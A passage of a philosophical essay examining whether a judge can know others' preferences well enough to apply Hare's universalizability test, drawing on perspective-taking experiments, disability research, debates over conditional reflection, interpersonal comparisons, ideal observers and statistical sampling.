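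### Felt and unfelt preferences

If the verdict depends on strength and direction, it is not obvious why the judge needs the experience as well. B could learn from a trustworthy friend of A's that A's dread is much stronger than B's own wish for the money. He could then compare the two without knowing how A's dread feels.

Hare thought that bare information of this kind might leave B unmoved. In an unpublished paper of 1949–50, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined himself as an interpreter in a Japanese prison camp, trying to persuade the commander not to send sick men to work on the railway. The interpreter asks the commander to visualise what each choice would bring about, then leaves him to choose. The Japanese had captured Hare himself at Singapore and made him work on the railway between Siam and Burma.

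The commander presumably already knows that sick men would rather stay in camp. Visualising their suffering may make him care about it, but he can care without feeling ill, as a mother can rush her son to hospital without feeling his pain. A judge who felt A's terror at full strength might be unable to weigh it against anything else. The example gives a good reason for the commander to picture the men's suffering vividly, but not for requiring him to feel exactly as bad as they do.

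Hare's wording causes a further problem, because people do not feel all their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that there is something it is like to suffer, since suffering includes a felt desire for it to stop. But many desires are evident only in what people do or would do. A may have wanted for years to keep his daughter from inheriting his debts and hardly ever thought about it. Some wishes concern things the person will never experience, such as Cheops's wish for a grand funeral.

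On most days A does not feel his wish about his daughter at all, though he would sell his house for it. If B feels the wish only as intensely as A does, then on most days he will give it no weight. If B feels it strongly enough to give it proper weight, he misrepresents A's state of mind by feeling something that A does not. Strong feelings can also mislead about how much someone wants something. A sentimental man may weep over the closure of the ward but refuse to pay any more tax to keep it open.

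Hare could have fixed this. The same entry notes that when he discussed people who fail to act on their principles, he recognised that choices, like feelings, can reveal preferences. He could have required B to know what it is like for A to suffer and, for preferences A does not feel, what A would give up to satisfy them. Nagel's and Paul's arguments do not apply to unfelt preferences, because these involve no experience that B could fail to know. But Hare would then have two signs of a preference's strength, feeling and willingness to sacrifice, and would need a way to weigh one against the other when comparing preferences.

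### Imagining and asking

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reported 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's perspective helps people judge more accurately what that person feels and wants. When the researchers described eight of their tests to 336 people, about 68 percent predicted that participants who took the other person's perspective would do better.

In the experiments, one group was told to put themselves in the other person's shoes, while a control group received no special instructions. In the first fifteen experiments, participants judged strangers by identifying emotions from photographs of faces, eyes or postures, telling real smiles from fake ones, or trying to spot lies. The instructed group reported trying harder to take the other person's perspective, but they were slightly less accurate than the control group, by about a quarter of a standard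 deviation.

Photographs of strangers provide little information, so nine more experiments used richer material, in many cases with couples. Participants predicted which activities, films or jokes another person would like, or what opinions that person held. Taking the other person's perspective did not reliably improve these predictions either. In one experiment it raised the number of exact predictions of a partner's opinions from 4.9 to 6.0 out of 21, but in a follow-up with the same kind of questions the perspective-takers did slightly worse than the control group. Across all 25 experiments, the effect on accuracy was small and negative, at −0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.32 to −0.13).

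The instructions made people rely less on their own point of view, most clearly in a test where they had to set aside something they knew and another person did not. But what they relied on instead was no more accurate. The researchers also cite an earlier study of married couples, who would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming their spouses agreed with them about everything. A judge who is like the other person may therefore come closer to that person's actual preferences by keeping his own tastes, as at Mackie's second stage, than by trying to imagine the other person's.

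The last experiment compared imagining with asking. It involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how far the other would agree with each of 20 statements. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

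| What the predictor did | Correlation with the partner's answers | Exact matches out of 20 | Exact matches the predictor expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 0.65–0.66 | 6.4–7.4 | 13.5–14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking helped a great deal, but only with the statements the couple had discussed. People who imagined their partner's day did worse than the control group on all three measures of accuracy, though the difference was statistically significant only for the average size of their errors. Some of the benefit of asking may have come from influence, because predictors who had asked about everything also ended up with opinions closer to their partners'.

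The predictors could not tell how well they were doing. Their average confidence was between 6.7 and 7.6 out of 10 whatever they had done, and it bore almost no relation to their accuracy. So if B has misjudged A, he will probably feel about as sure as if he had judged A correctly.

None of this refutes Hare, who never claimed that imagination informs us about other people. The tests also concerned fairly mild matters, and people in the control groups may have imagined the other person's perspective without instructions. A correlation of 0.50 shows that they knew quite a lot about their partners. The results do count against an official who has no reports from her patients and tries to compensate by imagining harder. Asking did not produce full representation either, since people who had discussed every statement a few minutes earlier still matched fewer than half of their partner's answers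 exactly. However, a near miss on a seven-point scale would often be enough to show which of two preferences is stronger.

Later work does not change this picture much. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a 2019 review by Epley and Eyal, concludes that taking another's perspective probably improves accuracy only in very specific circumstances, and that asking directly is the most widely effective method. Epley and Eyal both worked on the 25 experiments, so their review is not independent confirmation. *Measured but not induced perspective-taking predicts success in coalition Formation* (2025) reports two experiments on bargaining over coalitions. Participants prompted to take others' perspectives proposed larger coalitions and made more generous offers, but did not gain the economic benefits associated with habitually taking others' perspectives. Further analysis suggested that the prompt helped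 only those who actively engaged in the exercise. However, a person can do well in a negotiation without knowing what the other side feels.

There is less evidence about accuracy than the amount of research on perspective-taking might suggest. *Perspective-Taking and Reactions Toward Poor Performers in Groups* notes that researchers usually measure how intensely people take a perspective rather than what they infer from it. In a separate literature on accuracy, *A scoping review of empathic accuracy* identified 172 studies published up to September 2022. Some test whether people can tell what specific thoughts and feelings another person had. Others have people use a dial to track how someone feels from moment to moment, which comes closer to what B needs because it records changes in how good or bad the person feels.

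### What disabled people say about their lives

Outsiders' judgements about disability are a harder test, because the matter is serious and the judge often lacks the experience. For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 percent said their quality of life was good or excellent, though most outsiders seem to think such lives undesirable. People who were doing well and those who were doing badly gave similar accounts of what mattered, describing a balance between body, mind and spirit, and good relations with other people and their surroundings.

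The gap between how people imagine living with a disability and how disabled people rate their own lives can be very wide. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, cites a comparison between people paralysed by high spinal cord injuries and emergency staff. Of the paralysed people, 86 percent rated their quality of life as average or better, but only 17 percent of the staff expected to rate theirs that way after such an injury. The disability rights group Not Dead Yet compiled these figures for a campaign against assisted suicide, so it had a reason to choose striking ones. But emergency staff see such injuries far more often than most people do, and their expectations were still far from what the patients reported.

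One explanation is that outsiders picture the loss and leave out the rest. Someone who imagines being paralysed may think of the first week in hospital and forget that he would still have his friends, his work and the films he enjoys. Another is that disabled people have lowered their standards, so that "good" no longer means to them what it means to the staff. If so, the official cannot infer the strength of their preferences from their ratings alone. But lower standards cannot easily explain away a disabled person's firm wish to go on living. The people in Oregon who said they would rather be dead were predicting the opposite preference, so a judge who relied on them would get its direction wrong as well as its strength.

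Koch (2000), in *The illusion of paradox*, objected to calling the finding a paradox. It is surprising only to someone who trusts outsiders' guesses about these lives more than the reports of the people who live them. But the official should not replace a gloomy stereotype with a cheerful one, since nearly half of the people with moderate to serious disabilities did not describe their quality of life as good or excellent. She has to find out about the people her decision affects, and with 10,000 of them she would need a survey, or perhaps a language model that predicts their answers. She would still face the separate question of whether one mind could hold so many perspectives together.

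Asking works best with people who already know the life in question. A man who has just broken his neck may sincerely tell the official that he would rather die, and tell her a year later that he is glad to be alive. On the first day he has little more experience of living with paralysis than the emergency staff have. She could learn more about his future from people who have been paralysed for years, but she would then be putting what he will probably want later ahead of what he wants now. Hare says she should feel the man's preference as strongly as he does, but this does not help her decide which of these preferences to feel.

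## How other people's preferences are taken on and weighed against each other

Even if B learned exactly how much A dreads prison, he would only know a fact about A. Hare still had to explain why that fact should change what B is willing to prescribe, and how B should weigh A's dread against his own wish for his money. Hare gave the argument in a few pages of *Moral Thinking*, and Allan Gibbard set out its steps more explicitly in 1988. Daskal's *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking* (2019) quotes Hare's response: "Gibbard, unlike many writers, gets me right".

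### Moving the bicycle

In Hare's example, a driver cannot park unless he moves somebody else's bicycle, which the owner would mildly dislike. Hare gave no figures, but suppose for illustration that the driver wants to park with a strength of 5 and the owner wants his bicycle left alone with a strength of 2.

The driver first works out what he would prefer in the cyclist's exact position, with the cyclist's tastes. He would object, with a strength of 2, to the bicycle being moved. This preference is only hypothetical so far, since he is not the cyclist. The next step relies on a principle that Gibbard called conditional reflection, which holds that if I fully know what I would prefer in another's position, I now have an equally strong preference about what happens should I be in that position. The driver therefore now prefers, with a strength of 2, that nobody move the bicycle in the imaginary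 case where he is the cyclist.

If the driver judges that he ought to move the bicycle, universalizability commits him to the same judgement about the imaginary case, and this conflicts with the preference he has just acquired. Both preferences are now his own, and Hare thought he should treat them like any other two wants that conflict. If the bicycle had been his, and moving it had been a small nuisance compared with having nowhere to park, he would have moved it. He should do the same here, because his preference for parking has a strength of 5 and the acquired preference has a strength of 2.

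In *Hare and Moral Thinking*, Lebon divides the argument into numbered steps and introduces facts about other people's preferences near the beginning. The later steps depend on the logic of "I" and "ought", so they cannot correct a mistake about the facts. Suppose the cyclist is a doctor who may have to leave in a hurry during the night, and his objection to having his bicycle moved has a strength of 7. A driver who sees only an old bicycle and guesses 2 can follow every step correctly and still move a bicycle he ought to have left alone.

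The driver underestimated the cyclist's preference by 5, but the resulting loss is only 2, because he frustrated a preference of 7 to satisfy his own of 5. When only two people are involved and the driver knows the strength of his own preference, the loss is always smaller than the error, because he decides wrongly only when that strength lies between the true strength of the cyclist's preference and his guess.

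### Whether knowing a preference means acquiring it

Hare arrived at conditional reflection by thinking about suffering. In the reconstruction Elstein (2013) gives in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, people who are suffering want it to stop, and anyone who really understands that he would suffer in some situation wants the suffering to stop if he is ever in that situation. Hare then extended this claim to all preferences.

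Elstein defends Hare's theory but thinks this extension goes too far. I may know that I would want heroin if I were addicted to it, without now wanting anyone to give me heroin in that case. If I falsely believed that crisps were healthy, I would want to eat a lot of them, but I do not now want to be given lots of them in that case. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, gives the example of sadism. Knowing that he would wish to cause pain if he were a sadist does not make him now wish to cause it in that case.

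Hare thought the principle was true because of what "I" means. On his view, to call an imagined person "I" is already to care about satisfying that person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how logic could dictate anyone's attitude to a situation that is really possible. Rabinowicz suggests treating the principle as a requirement of rationality instead. Bas van Fraassen showed that people who violate a similar principle for beliefs can be led to accept bets on which they are certain to lose, provided they think the imagined situation has some chance of occurring. Rabinowicz points out that Hare cannot use this defence, because the driver has no chance of turning out to be the cyclist.

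The dispute affects what full representation would require. Suppose a creditor has read every letter A ever wrote but feels no concern for the case in which he is A. If Hare was right, the creditor does not yet fully know what A wants, and more letters will not help because he lacks concern. If Hare was wrong, the creditor may have all the knowledge the test requires and still have no new preference to weigh against his old one.

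Elstein's solution is to restrict the principle. We usually adopt the preferences we would have in another person's place because they are a guide to that person's interests, and when they are a bad guide, we correct them. Someone who likes strawberry ice cream best but has mixed up the tubs may ask for the one that contains chocolate. I now want to be given strawberry if I am ever in that position.

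This gives the hospital official a way to deal with the newly paralysed man who says he would rather die. She should take on the preference he would have if he knew what his life would be like. But she then needs to know something that the man does not. B has the same problem if A dreads prison partly because of a false rumour that the jailers beat debtors. B has to work out how much A would still dread prison if A knew the truth.

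The restriction also reduces what the judge has to find out. Ronald Dworkin called preferences that are not about one's own life, such as a wish that one's friends do well, "external preferences". If a utilitarian counts them, people with many friends get more than their share of consideration. Elstein argues that conditional reflection does not lead us to take on other people's external preferences. I can understand what it is to care about Venice without wanting Venice to survive in the hypothetical case where I care about it. If he is right, the legislator can ignore what people with no stake in the matter want to happen to debtors.

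It is not always obvious which preferences are external. Gibbard (2006), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, recalls people in Ghana telling him that having a big funeral mattered greatly to them. This puzzled him until he thought of a funeral as a sign of how much a person is loved and respected, which seemed an understandable thing to care about. Even so, he thought people might differ in whether they care, for their own sake, how others regard them after death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions several ways to distinguish external preferences from others, and comments that having to choose between them is awkward for a theory that was supposed to follow from the logic of words.

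Daskal's version of the argument is more modest than Hare's. Hare applied conditional reflection to both preferences and prescriptions, because he thought a prescription expresses a preference. Daskal is unsure whether the principle holds for preferences, and relies on what people would prescribe if they were well informed about values. Suppose A, a debtor, has been taught that debtors are worthless and agrees that he should go to prison. B may have to take on what A would prescribe if A recognised his own worth. To do that, B needs a view of A's worth, which he cannot get just by finding out what A wants. Daskal thinks the restricted argument puts real constraints on moral judgements, but leads to utilitarianism only as part of a longer argument.

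### Preferences about different cases

Even if the driver acquires the cyclist's preference, it is not clear why he has to weigh it against his own. His wish to park is about the actual street, while the preference he has acquired is about an imaginary case in which he is the cyclist. If he moves the bicycle, he gets what he wants in the actual case and frustrates no preference about the imaginary one, which never happens. G. F. Schueler made this objection in 1984, and Ingmar Persson developed it in 1989. Rabinowicz, who worked on it with Bertil Strömberg, calls it the no-conflict problem.

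Elstein replies that Schueler misread Hare. When the driver judges that he ought to move the bicycle, he must also want it moved in the imaginary case, and there his two preferences do conflict. Rabinowicz agrees that this works for two people, but not for three.

His example is a professor who wants to cycle to his office with a strength of 4. Two students are waiting for him and would like him to drive, with strengths of 3 and 2. A utilitarian would tell him to drive, since the students' preferences add up to 5. But if the professor follows Hare's procedure, he extends his wish to cycle to the case in which he is the first student, where it outweighs a preference of 3, and then to the case in which he is the second, where it outweighs a preference of 2. He never weighs his wish against both students' preferences together, so he cycles. By the same reasoning, an official who wanted to close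 the ward with a strength of 4 could overrule 10,000 patients who each wanted it open with a strength of 3.

Persson suggested that the professor pretend not to know which of the three people he is, and treat each possibility as equally likely. This resembles John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Persson's method produces the utilitarian answer, but Hare did not want moral reasoning to depend on pretending.

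Rabinowicz and Strömberg proposed another solution in 1996. The professor has three preferences about three cases, which can be written (+4, −3, −2), with a plus sign for cycling. To make a moral judgement he needs the same preference about all three, (x, x, x). They suggest that he should change his preferences as little as possible to get there. If we measure the size of the change as a straight-line distance, he has to choose the x that makes

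(4 − x)² + (−3 − x)² + (−2 − x)²

as small as possible. The answer is the average, −1/3, so he ought to drive. The average is negative exactly when the total is, so this method always agrees with the utilitarian.

This result depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the absolute differences instead of their squares, a measure called city-block distance, the best x is the middle value, −2. The professor should still drive, but in other cases the two measures can disagree. Suppose one patient wants a ward open with a strength of 6, and two taxpayers want it closed with a strength of 1 each. The average is +4/3 and the middle value is −1, so the ward stays open under the squared measure but closes under the city-block measure.

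The choice of distance measure affects how much the judge has to know. When an odd number of people each prefer one of two options, the middle value falls on the majority's side, so a judge who used city-block distance would need to know only which option each person preferred, not how strongly. She would also get no verdict in a case like the bicycle, because with two opposed preferences every value between them is equally close. Rabinowicz is puzzled that the squared measure leads to utilitarianism, since squaring gives extra weight to large differences, which looks like a concern for fairness that utilitarians do not have. Elstein answers that we already weigh our own conflicting wants in proportion to their strength, so we should treat other people's in the same way. That is a reason for the squared measure, but it comes from a view about how to weigh preferences, not from universalizability.

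Elstein offers his own solution, which Rabinowicz thinks is closer to Hare. The professor treats each of the three preferences as a reason for or against cycling, and universalizes each reason separately before he reaches an overall judgement. All three reasons then apply to the actual case, and he can add them up: 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. Rabinowicz does not know what entitles the professor to turn a mere preference into a moral reason. Elstein says that anyone who counts a preference in his moral thinking is already treating it as a reason, and that reasons must be universal. This seems right about people who do count other people's preferences. But it does not yet give a reason to start counting them to someone who thinks, as in Munzer's example, that what matters is whether God can accept the act.

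Zeno Vendler argued in 1988 that there is no gap to fill. When the professor imagines being one of the students, he imagines the same afternoon from the student's point of view, not a different world in which he has become someone else. All three preferences are then about one situation, and they conflict.

Rabinowicz finds this attractive but thinks it leaves Hare worse off. Conditional reflection depends on a person's concern for himself, and that concern does not apply if the professor is really imagining the student. Elstein replies that the principle can cover points of view as well as situations, but this assumes that the professor cares about someone else's point of view, which Rabinowicz doubts. Elstein instead objects that Vendler's argument makes no use of universalizability. If it worked, anyone who merely understood what other people wanted would have to be impartial. Vendler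 also assumed that morality requires us to be indifferent between points of view, which Hare was trying to prove.

### A common scale

The bicycle argument also assumes that the driver's 5 and the cyclist's 2 are on the same scale. Rabinowicz says Hare more or less took this for granted.

We can measure one person's preferences by the risks she would take. Gibbard's example is someone who will cross a road to get a chocolate bar as long as her risk of being killed by a car is no higher than one in a million. For her, the benefit of the chocolate is one-millionth of the harm of being killed. This method compares her preferences with each other, but not with anyone else's. If we multiply all the cyclist's figures by three, they still describe the same choices and attitudes to risk. But his objection to having the bicycle moved rises from 2 to 6, so the driver has to leave it where it is.

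Conditional reflection cannot supply the missing scale. It requires the driver to acquire a preference as strong as the cyclist's, but he cannot know whether he has done so unless the strengths of the two preferences are already comparable. Learning more about the cyclist's choices would not help him. The conceptual version of the information objection therefore applies here, at least if only preferences can be used to make the comparison.

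Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, distinguish two kinds of interpersonal comparison. One concerns how well off people are. For example, Greaves and Lederman are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome was. The other concerns how much people gain or lose. When Donald gives five dollars towards a mosquito net, he loses far less than the child who gets the net can expect to gain. Hare needs comparisons of gains and losses. Greaves and Lederman think it is obvious that some of these are true, and that no sensible public policy could do without them. These comparisons pose a difficulty for people who define well-being by preferences, since each person's preferences form a separate ranking. Someone who thinks that well-being consists in pleasure could look for similarities between people's brains instead.

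If the official asked how much each person would pay to keep the ward open, a rich man might offer more than a poor one simply because he would miss the money less. Greaves and Lederman make a similar criticism of economists who claim to avoid interpersonal comparisons, arguing that they in effect assume an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone.

In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi suggested a way to compare people using only preferences. We can prefer being one person in one situation to being another person in another, which philosophers call an extended preference. Gibbard dislikes asparagus and his wife loves it, but he wants to eat it in the hypothetical case where he is her and has her tastes. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Either of them can rank the four possibilities of being Makena or Laurence, with that person's tastes, and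 eating meat or fish.

The driver could do the same with the bicycle. He imagines an equal chance of being himself or the cyclist, and asks whether he would rather have the bicycle moved or left alone. He might rank being the driver with a parking space 5 points above being the driver without one, and being the cyclist with his bicycle undisturbed 2 points above being the cyclist after the move. If so, moving the bicycle is better on average by (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5 points. The numbers are comparable because they all come from one ranking, the driver's. Harsanyi proved that anyone who chooses rules this way, and whose preferences satisfy the standard conditions of decision theory, will prefer the rules that produce the greatest total.

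However, the cyclist may have a different ranking. The driver might think that where the bicycle stands hardly affects how good it is to be the cyclist, while the cyclist disagrees. Harsanyi thought that people's extended preferences must ultimately coincide. An influential argument for this starts from the causes of people's different wants, such as their upbringing. If the descriptions of the lives being ranked include those causes, nothing seems to be left that would make two people rank them differently.

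*Extended preferences* (Broome 1998) rejects the attempt to base comparisons on such rankings, objecting that the argument for doing so confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Suppose a monk and a banker each rank the life of a monk, including a monk's upbringing, against the life of a banker, including a banker's upbringing. They are ranking the same two lives, but their own upbringings still influence their answers, so they can disagree. Broome concludes that if information about well-being could come only from preferences, there would be no interpersonal comparisons. He takes this as a reason to look for information elsewhere.

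Greaves and Lederman are more sympathetic to extended preferences. They see nothing strange in saying that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, even though he will never have the choice. But they too deny that everyone must have the same extended preferences, and they think any theory built on them must have one of three defects. It may contradict what people prefer for their own lives, as it would if B's ranking put A's life in prison above A's life outside. It may leave a vast number of comparisons undecided, as it could if it accepted only those on which everyone agreed. If it avoids both defects, it has to make the connection between preferences and well-being holistic and ungrounded, which they find deeply unattractive.

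Elstein instead assumes that each person's preferences, taken as a whole, are as strong as anyone else's, and measures each preference by its place among that person's others. This works fairly well for people who want similar things. If A and B would both give up almost anything to stay alive, we can compare the prison and the money with that. The method works less well for someone who cares little about anything, because it scales up his mild wishes to match other people's desperate ones. B also has to find out more, since he cannot tell how strong A's dread of prison is without knowing what else A cares about.

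Comparisons may be possible in some cases and not in others. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models them as an incomplete ordering, which ranks some people's states against each other and leaves other pairs unranked. The same idea applies to the strengths of preferences. If every reasonable scale puts the cyclist's objection between 1 and 4, the driver's 5 is stronger and he may move the bicycle. If reasonable scales put it anywhere from 3 to 8, there is no verdict for even an archangel to find. On this view, the conceptual version of the objection is correct about some cases but wrong about the many in which one person stands to lose far more than another gains.

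### Williams and the World Agent

Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could be the judge Hare described. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he argued that Hare's method treats everybody's preferences as though they belonged to a single being, the World Agent. This being wants the ward both to close and to stay open, and is devoted both to every religion and to eliminating each of them. Williams thought that a person with such conflicting wants would be in a very bad state. A real person uses her own character and commitments to decide which of her wants to act on, but a judge who has absorbed all preferences equally no longer has a point of view of her own from which to decide. Connie Rosati similarly questions whether an ideal adviser could take in all the lives she might lead and still be herself.

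Hare's bicycle example contains part of a reply. The driver is still a driver who wants to park, but he acquires a preference about what should happen if he were the cyclist. He must still consider his own situation among the others. Hare also thought that people should reason this way only occasionally and live mostly by settled principles and attachments.

This answers the charge that the judge must lose himself, but not the charge that he has no way to decide. Hare wanted him to settle conflicts between other people's preferences as he would settle conflicts between his own. But people do not always act on their strongest want. A man who is trying to give up smoking may want a cigarette more than anything else and still side with his weaker wish to stop, because he thinks that wish is the one worth having. If the judge treats other people's preferences in this way, he will weigh them by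 his own values and no longer be impartial. If he goes by strength alone, he is not treating them as he treats his own. He could know exactly how strong each preference is and still not know which method to use.

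## Whether a moral standard must be one that people can apply

The last premise of the information objection is that a test no agent can complete can neither be what morality consists in nor guide us. Critics of utilitarianism had long complained, similarly, that nobody could do the calculations it seemed to demand. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, answered that these critics had failed to separate an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for making decisions. If the same answer works for universalizability tests, the objection may defeat them as decision procedures but not as moral standards.

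### Standards and decision procedures

Act-utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative would produce more good. Bales's *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973, in Polish) begins with the practical objections to this view. One is that a man who sits down on the riverbank to compare the results of saving a drowning swimmer with those of leaving him has in effect decided to leave him. Another is that calculating is also an act with results, so a thorough utilitarian would have to calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end.

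Bales replied that these complaints assume that anyone who accepts the utilitarian account of rightness must decide by comparing consequences. The account puts no logical limit on how people look for the right act. They can follow rules that have worked before, or even consult a horoscope. Someone in a burning building who tried to calculate from Newton's laws whether he would survive a jump would die in the fire, but nobody concludes that Newton's laws have no practical use.

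In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) distinguished objective consequentialism, a standard for which acts are right, from subjective consequentialism, the view that people should work out the consequences whenever they face a choice. His character Juan accepts only the first. Juan looks after his wife because he loves her, though he would change his life if he came to think it morally indefensible. Railton argued that people can avoid endless calculation by developing settled dispositions to act at once in an emergency and to spend more time on a decision when it looks important or its results are hard to predict.

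*Decision Procedures, Standards of Rightness and Impartiality* (Stark 1997) applies the distinction to ideal observers. John Kekes describes a Mrs Jones whose husband, a middle-aged bank manager, has taken to all-night disco dancing and hitch-hiking to California. According to Kekes, Firth's theory would have her think about this as a disinterested stranger would. Stark answers that Firth was explaining what makes moral principles true and did not tell people to imitate the observer. An impartial observer could approve of a principle that lets Mrs Jones care more about her own husband than about other people's husbands.

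Stark defends Rawls in the same way against Marilyn Friedman, who doubted that anyone could tell whether they had set aside all knowledge of their own circumstances. Rawls wanted people to reason about what the imaginary parties would choose, not to set aside this knowledge themselves. He wrote that "there exists no practicable way actually to carry out this deliberative process".

The defence works better for Firth than for Hare. Firth was analysing what moral statements mean, but Hare also offered a method of argument, and B cannot use that method if he has no idea what prison would be like for A. Hare responded to this problem by dividing moral thinking into two levels, one of which is for people who lack time and knowledge.

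Bales's account of how a standard helps people who cannot apply it also has a gap. He says that they learn from it what to look for and can use it to judge their rules of thumb, since a good rule is one whose acceptance leads to more right acts. But to judge a rule this way, somebody has to know which acts were right in a fair number of cases. Physicists could check Newton's laws by dropping things, but if nobody can ever know which acts meet the moral standard, nobody can tell whether following a rule of thumb leads to more right acts than choosing at random.

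So Bales has a good answer to the practical version of the objection but none yet to the epistemic version. But his opponents cannot simply abandon standards that depend on unknown facts. *Assessing Decision Procedures* (2012) discusses Fred Feldman's argument that any plausible moral theory gives weight to features an agent may not know about. A man who has forgotten what he promised may not know how to follow even a rule as simple as "keep your promises". Feldman concludes that any such theory needs both a criterion of rightness and a procedure that people can use.

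### Predicting an ideal observer

Kawall responds to doubts raised by Zagzebski and in Sayre-McCord's discussion of Hume by trying to show that people often do know what an ideal observer would approve of. Another worry in Sayre-McCord's discussion is that the observer would consider subtle and long-term effects that we know nothing about.

Two of the other critics thought the ideal observer distracts philosophers from better methods. Margaret Urban Walker complained that philosophers seldom picture a moral agent as a close friend, a gifted counsellor or a trained anthropologist, all of whom know ways to find out what a situation is like for the people in it. Friedman recommended conversation, because a person may not notice her own hostility towards the old or the disabled even when it is plain to everyone else.

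Kawall first replies that predicting a reaction does not require sharing the viewpoint behind it. A zoologist can predict how a bat will react without having sonar, even if Nagel was right that she cannot know what it is like to be a bat. Kawall also welcomes Walker's and Friedman's methods, because if talking to people exposes bias and uncovers facts, anyone who wants to know what a fully informed and impartial observer would think has good reason to talk to them.

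His second reply, like Goldman's account of simulation, relies on reliabilism, the theory that a reliable process can give people knowledge. The believer doesn't need to be certain or to know that she knows. Requiring her to know that she knows would lead to another regress, because she would then have to know that she knows that she knows. In ordinary cases she can also give reasons, such as that an act involves torture, that she condemns it, and that her condemnation fits her reactions to other kinds of cruelty.

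Kawall sees no reason to take seriously the worry that the observer would care about facts we would never think of, so that her view of a white lie might depend on the weather on the fifth planet of Alpha Centauri. He thinks the worry is especially weak if we define the observer as virtuous as well as omniscient, because virtuous human beings take no interest in such things. He points to Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933. If a well-informed and virtuous person devoted her life to relieving poverty, a virtuous observer would probably approve of doing so.

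Other missing facts, such as an accomplished liar's real motives or an act's unexpected consequences, do matter. Kawall replies that every plausible theory has hard cases. Utilitarians have to guess at the effects of their acts, and Kantians have trouble deciding which maxims could serve as universal laws. This is true, but it does not show that all theories have equally many hard cases. A legislator who believed that nobody may imprison a person for debt would have her answer without needing more information about debtors, though she might be wrong.

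Kawall's last reply addresses the worry that it is unfair to hold people to a standard when they could not have known what it required. He distinguishes right acts from justified ones, which are appropriate given limits to the agent's knowledge that are not her fault, and argues that blame depends on whether an act was justified. In one of his examples, a lunatic puts fluoride in a village's water to poison everyone, but happens to add just enough to strengthen their teeth. The act was right, but the lunatic deserves no praise. If B makes careful enquiries and still misjudges A, his act may be wrong, but we need not blame him.

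This deals with the unfairness, but it helps B less while he is still deciding. On Kawall's view the ideal observer also determines which acts are justified, so B must still predict how the observer would judge him. That prediction has at least become easier, because the observer would be judging a man who knows only what B could have known.

### Checking the predictions

The zoologist can check her claims about the bat by watching it, whereas nobody has ever watched an ideal observer react. Kawall says that our judgements come to match the observer's as we learn more about a case and correct for our biases, but this is the claim the critic wants evidence for.

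Moral exemplars cannot give us an independent check on our moral opinions, because we use those opinions to choose the exemplars. Railton makes a similar point in a footnote about judging what is valuable in itself. He writes that since nobody is ideally informed, the best we can do is give more weight to people who come nearer to that condition, then corrects this to people we *think* come nearer. Exemplars also disagree. Dorothy Day was a pacifist who opposed fighting even against Nazi Germany, and many people we admire as much as her fought in that war.

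Kawall can answer that reliabilism does not require anyone to check that their judgements are reliable. A person with good eyesight knows that there is a tree in front of her even if she has never had an eye test. But then whether we know a great deal about right and wrong or much less depends on whether our moral judgements are reliable guides to the observer's. Kawall has shown that we can know the observer's verdicts, which refutes a critic who says that we never could, but he has not shown how much of this knowledge we have.

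Some indirect checks are possible. Suppose a panel judges a hundred proposed ward closures from two-page summaries, then judges them again after reading the complete files. If the files change the verdict in only three cases, the panel can usually reach the verdict it would reach with much more information from a summary alone. If they change it in forty, the summaries are too unreliable to trust. This experiment would not directly test the effect of facts that no file contains, and it would not reveal a prejudice the whole panel shares. But it could show in which kinds of cases more information tends to change the verdict.

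We can also sometimes see that the missing facts would not matter. Suppose B considers having A flogged to amuse his dinner guests. B does not know how well A bears pain or how much the guests would enjoy it. On any plausible assumption about either, A would lose far more than the guests would gain. B can therefore know the result of a test that weighs preferences without carrying out the test.

### Estimating the effect of closing a ward

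The hospital official can also use statistics to simplify the task. To represent all 10,000 people under every outcome of every option, she would have had to imagine 150,000 positions. If the verdict depends on the total effect on those people, she needs only the average effect, which she can estimate from a sample.

Suppose that she draws 400 people at random and finds out how much each would gain or lose if the ward closed, measured in points on a common scale. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the effects vary from person to person, is 10. The standard error of the average, which is roughly how far a sample's average typically falls from the true one, is

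10 / √400 = 0.5 points.

In about 95 percent of such samples, the average is within 1.96 standard errors of the true average, so she knows the average effect to within about 1 point. If her sample shows an average loss of 3 points, the true loss is probably between 2 and 4 points a person, or between 20,000 and 40,000 points in all. She can be fairly confident that closing the ward would do more harm than good. At ten minutes for each position, the work for all three options falls from 25,000 hours to 1,000.

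A random sample of 400 would be almost as informative about ten million people as about 10,000, so premise 2 does not always get stronger as more people are affected. Whether a sample is large enough depends mainly on how close the decision is. If the sample showed an average loss of half a point, the true average could be a loss or a gain, and she would need to sample about four times as many people to halve the margin of error.

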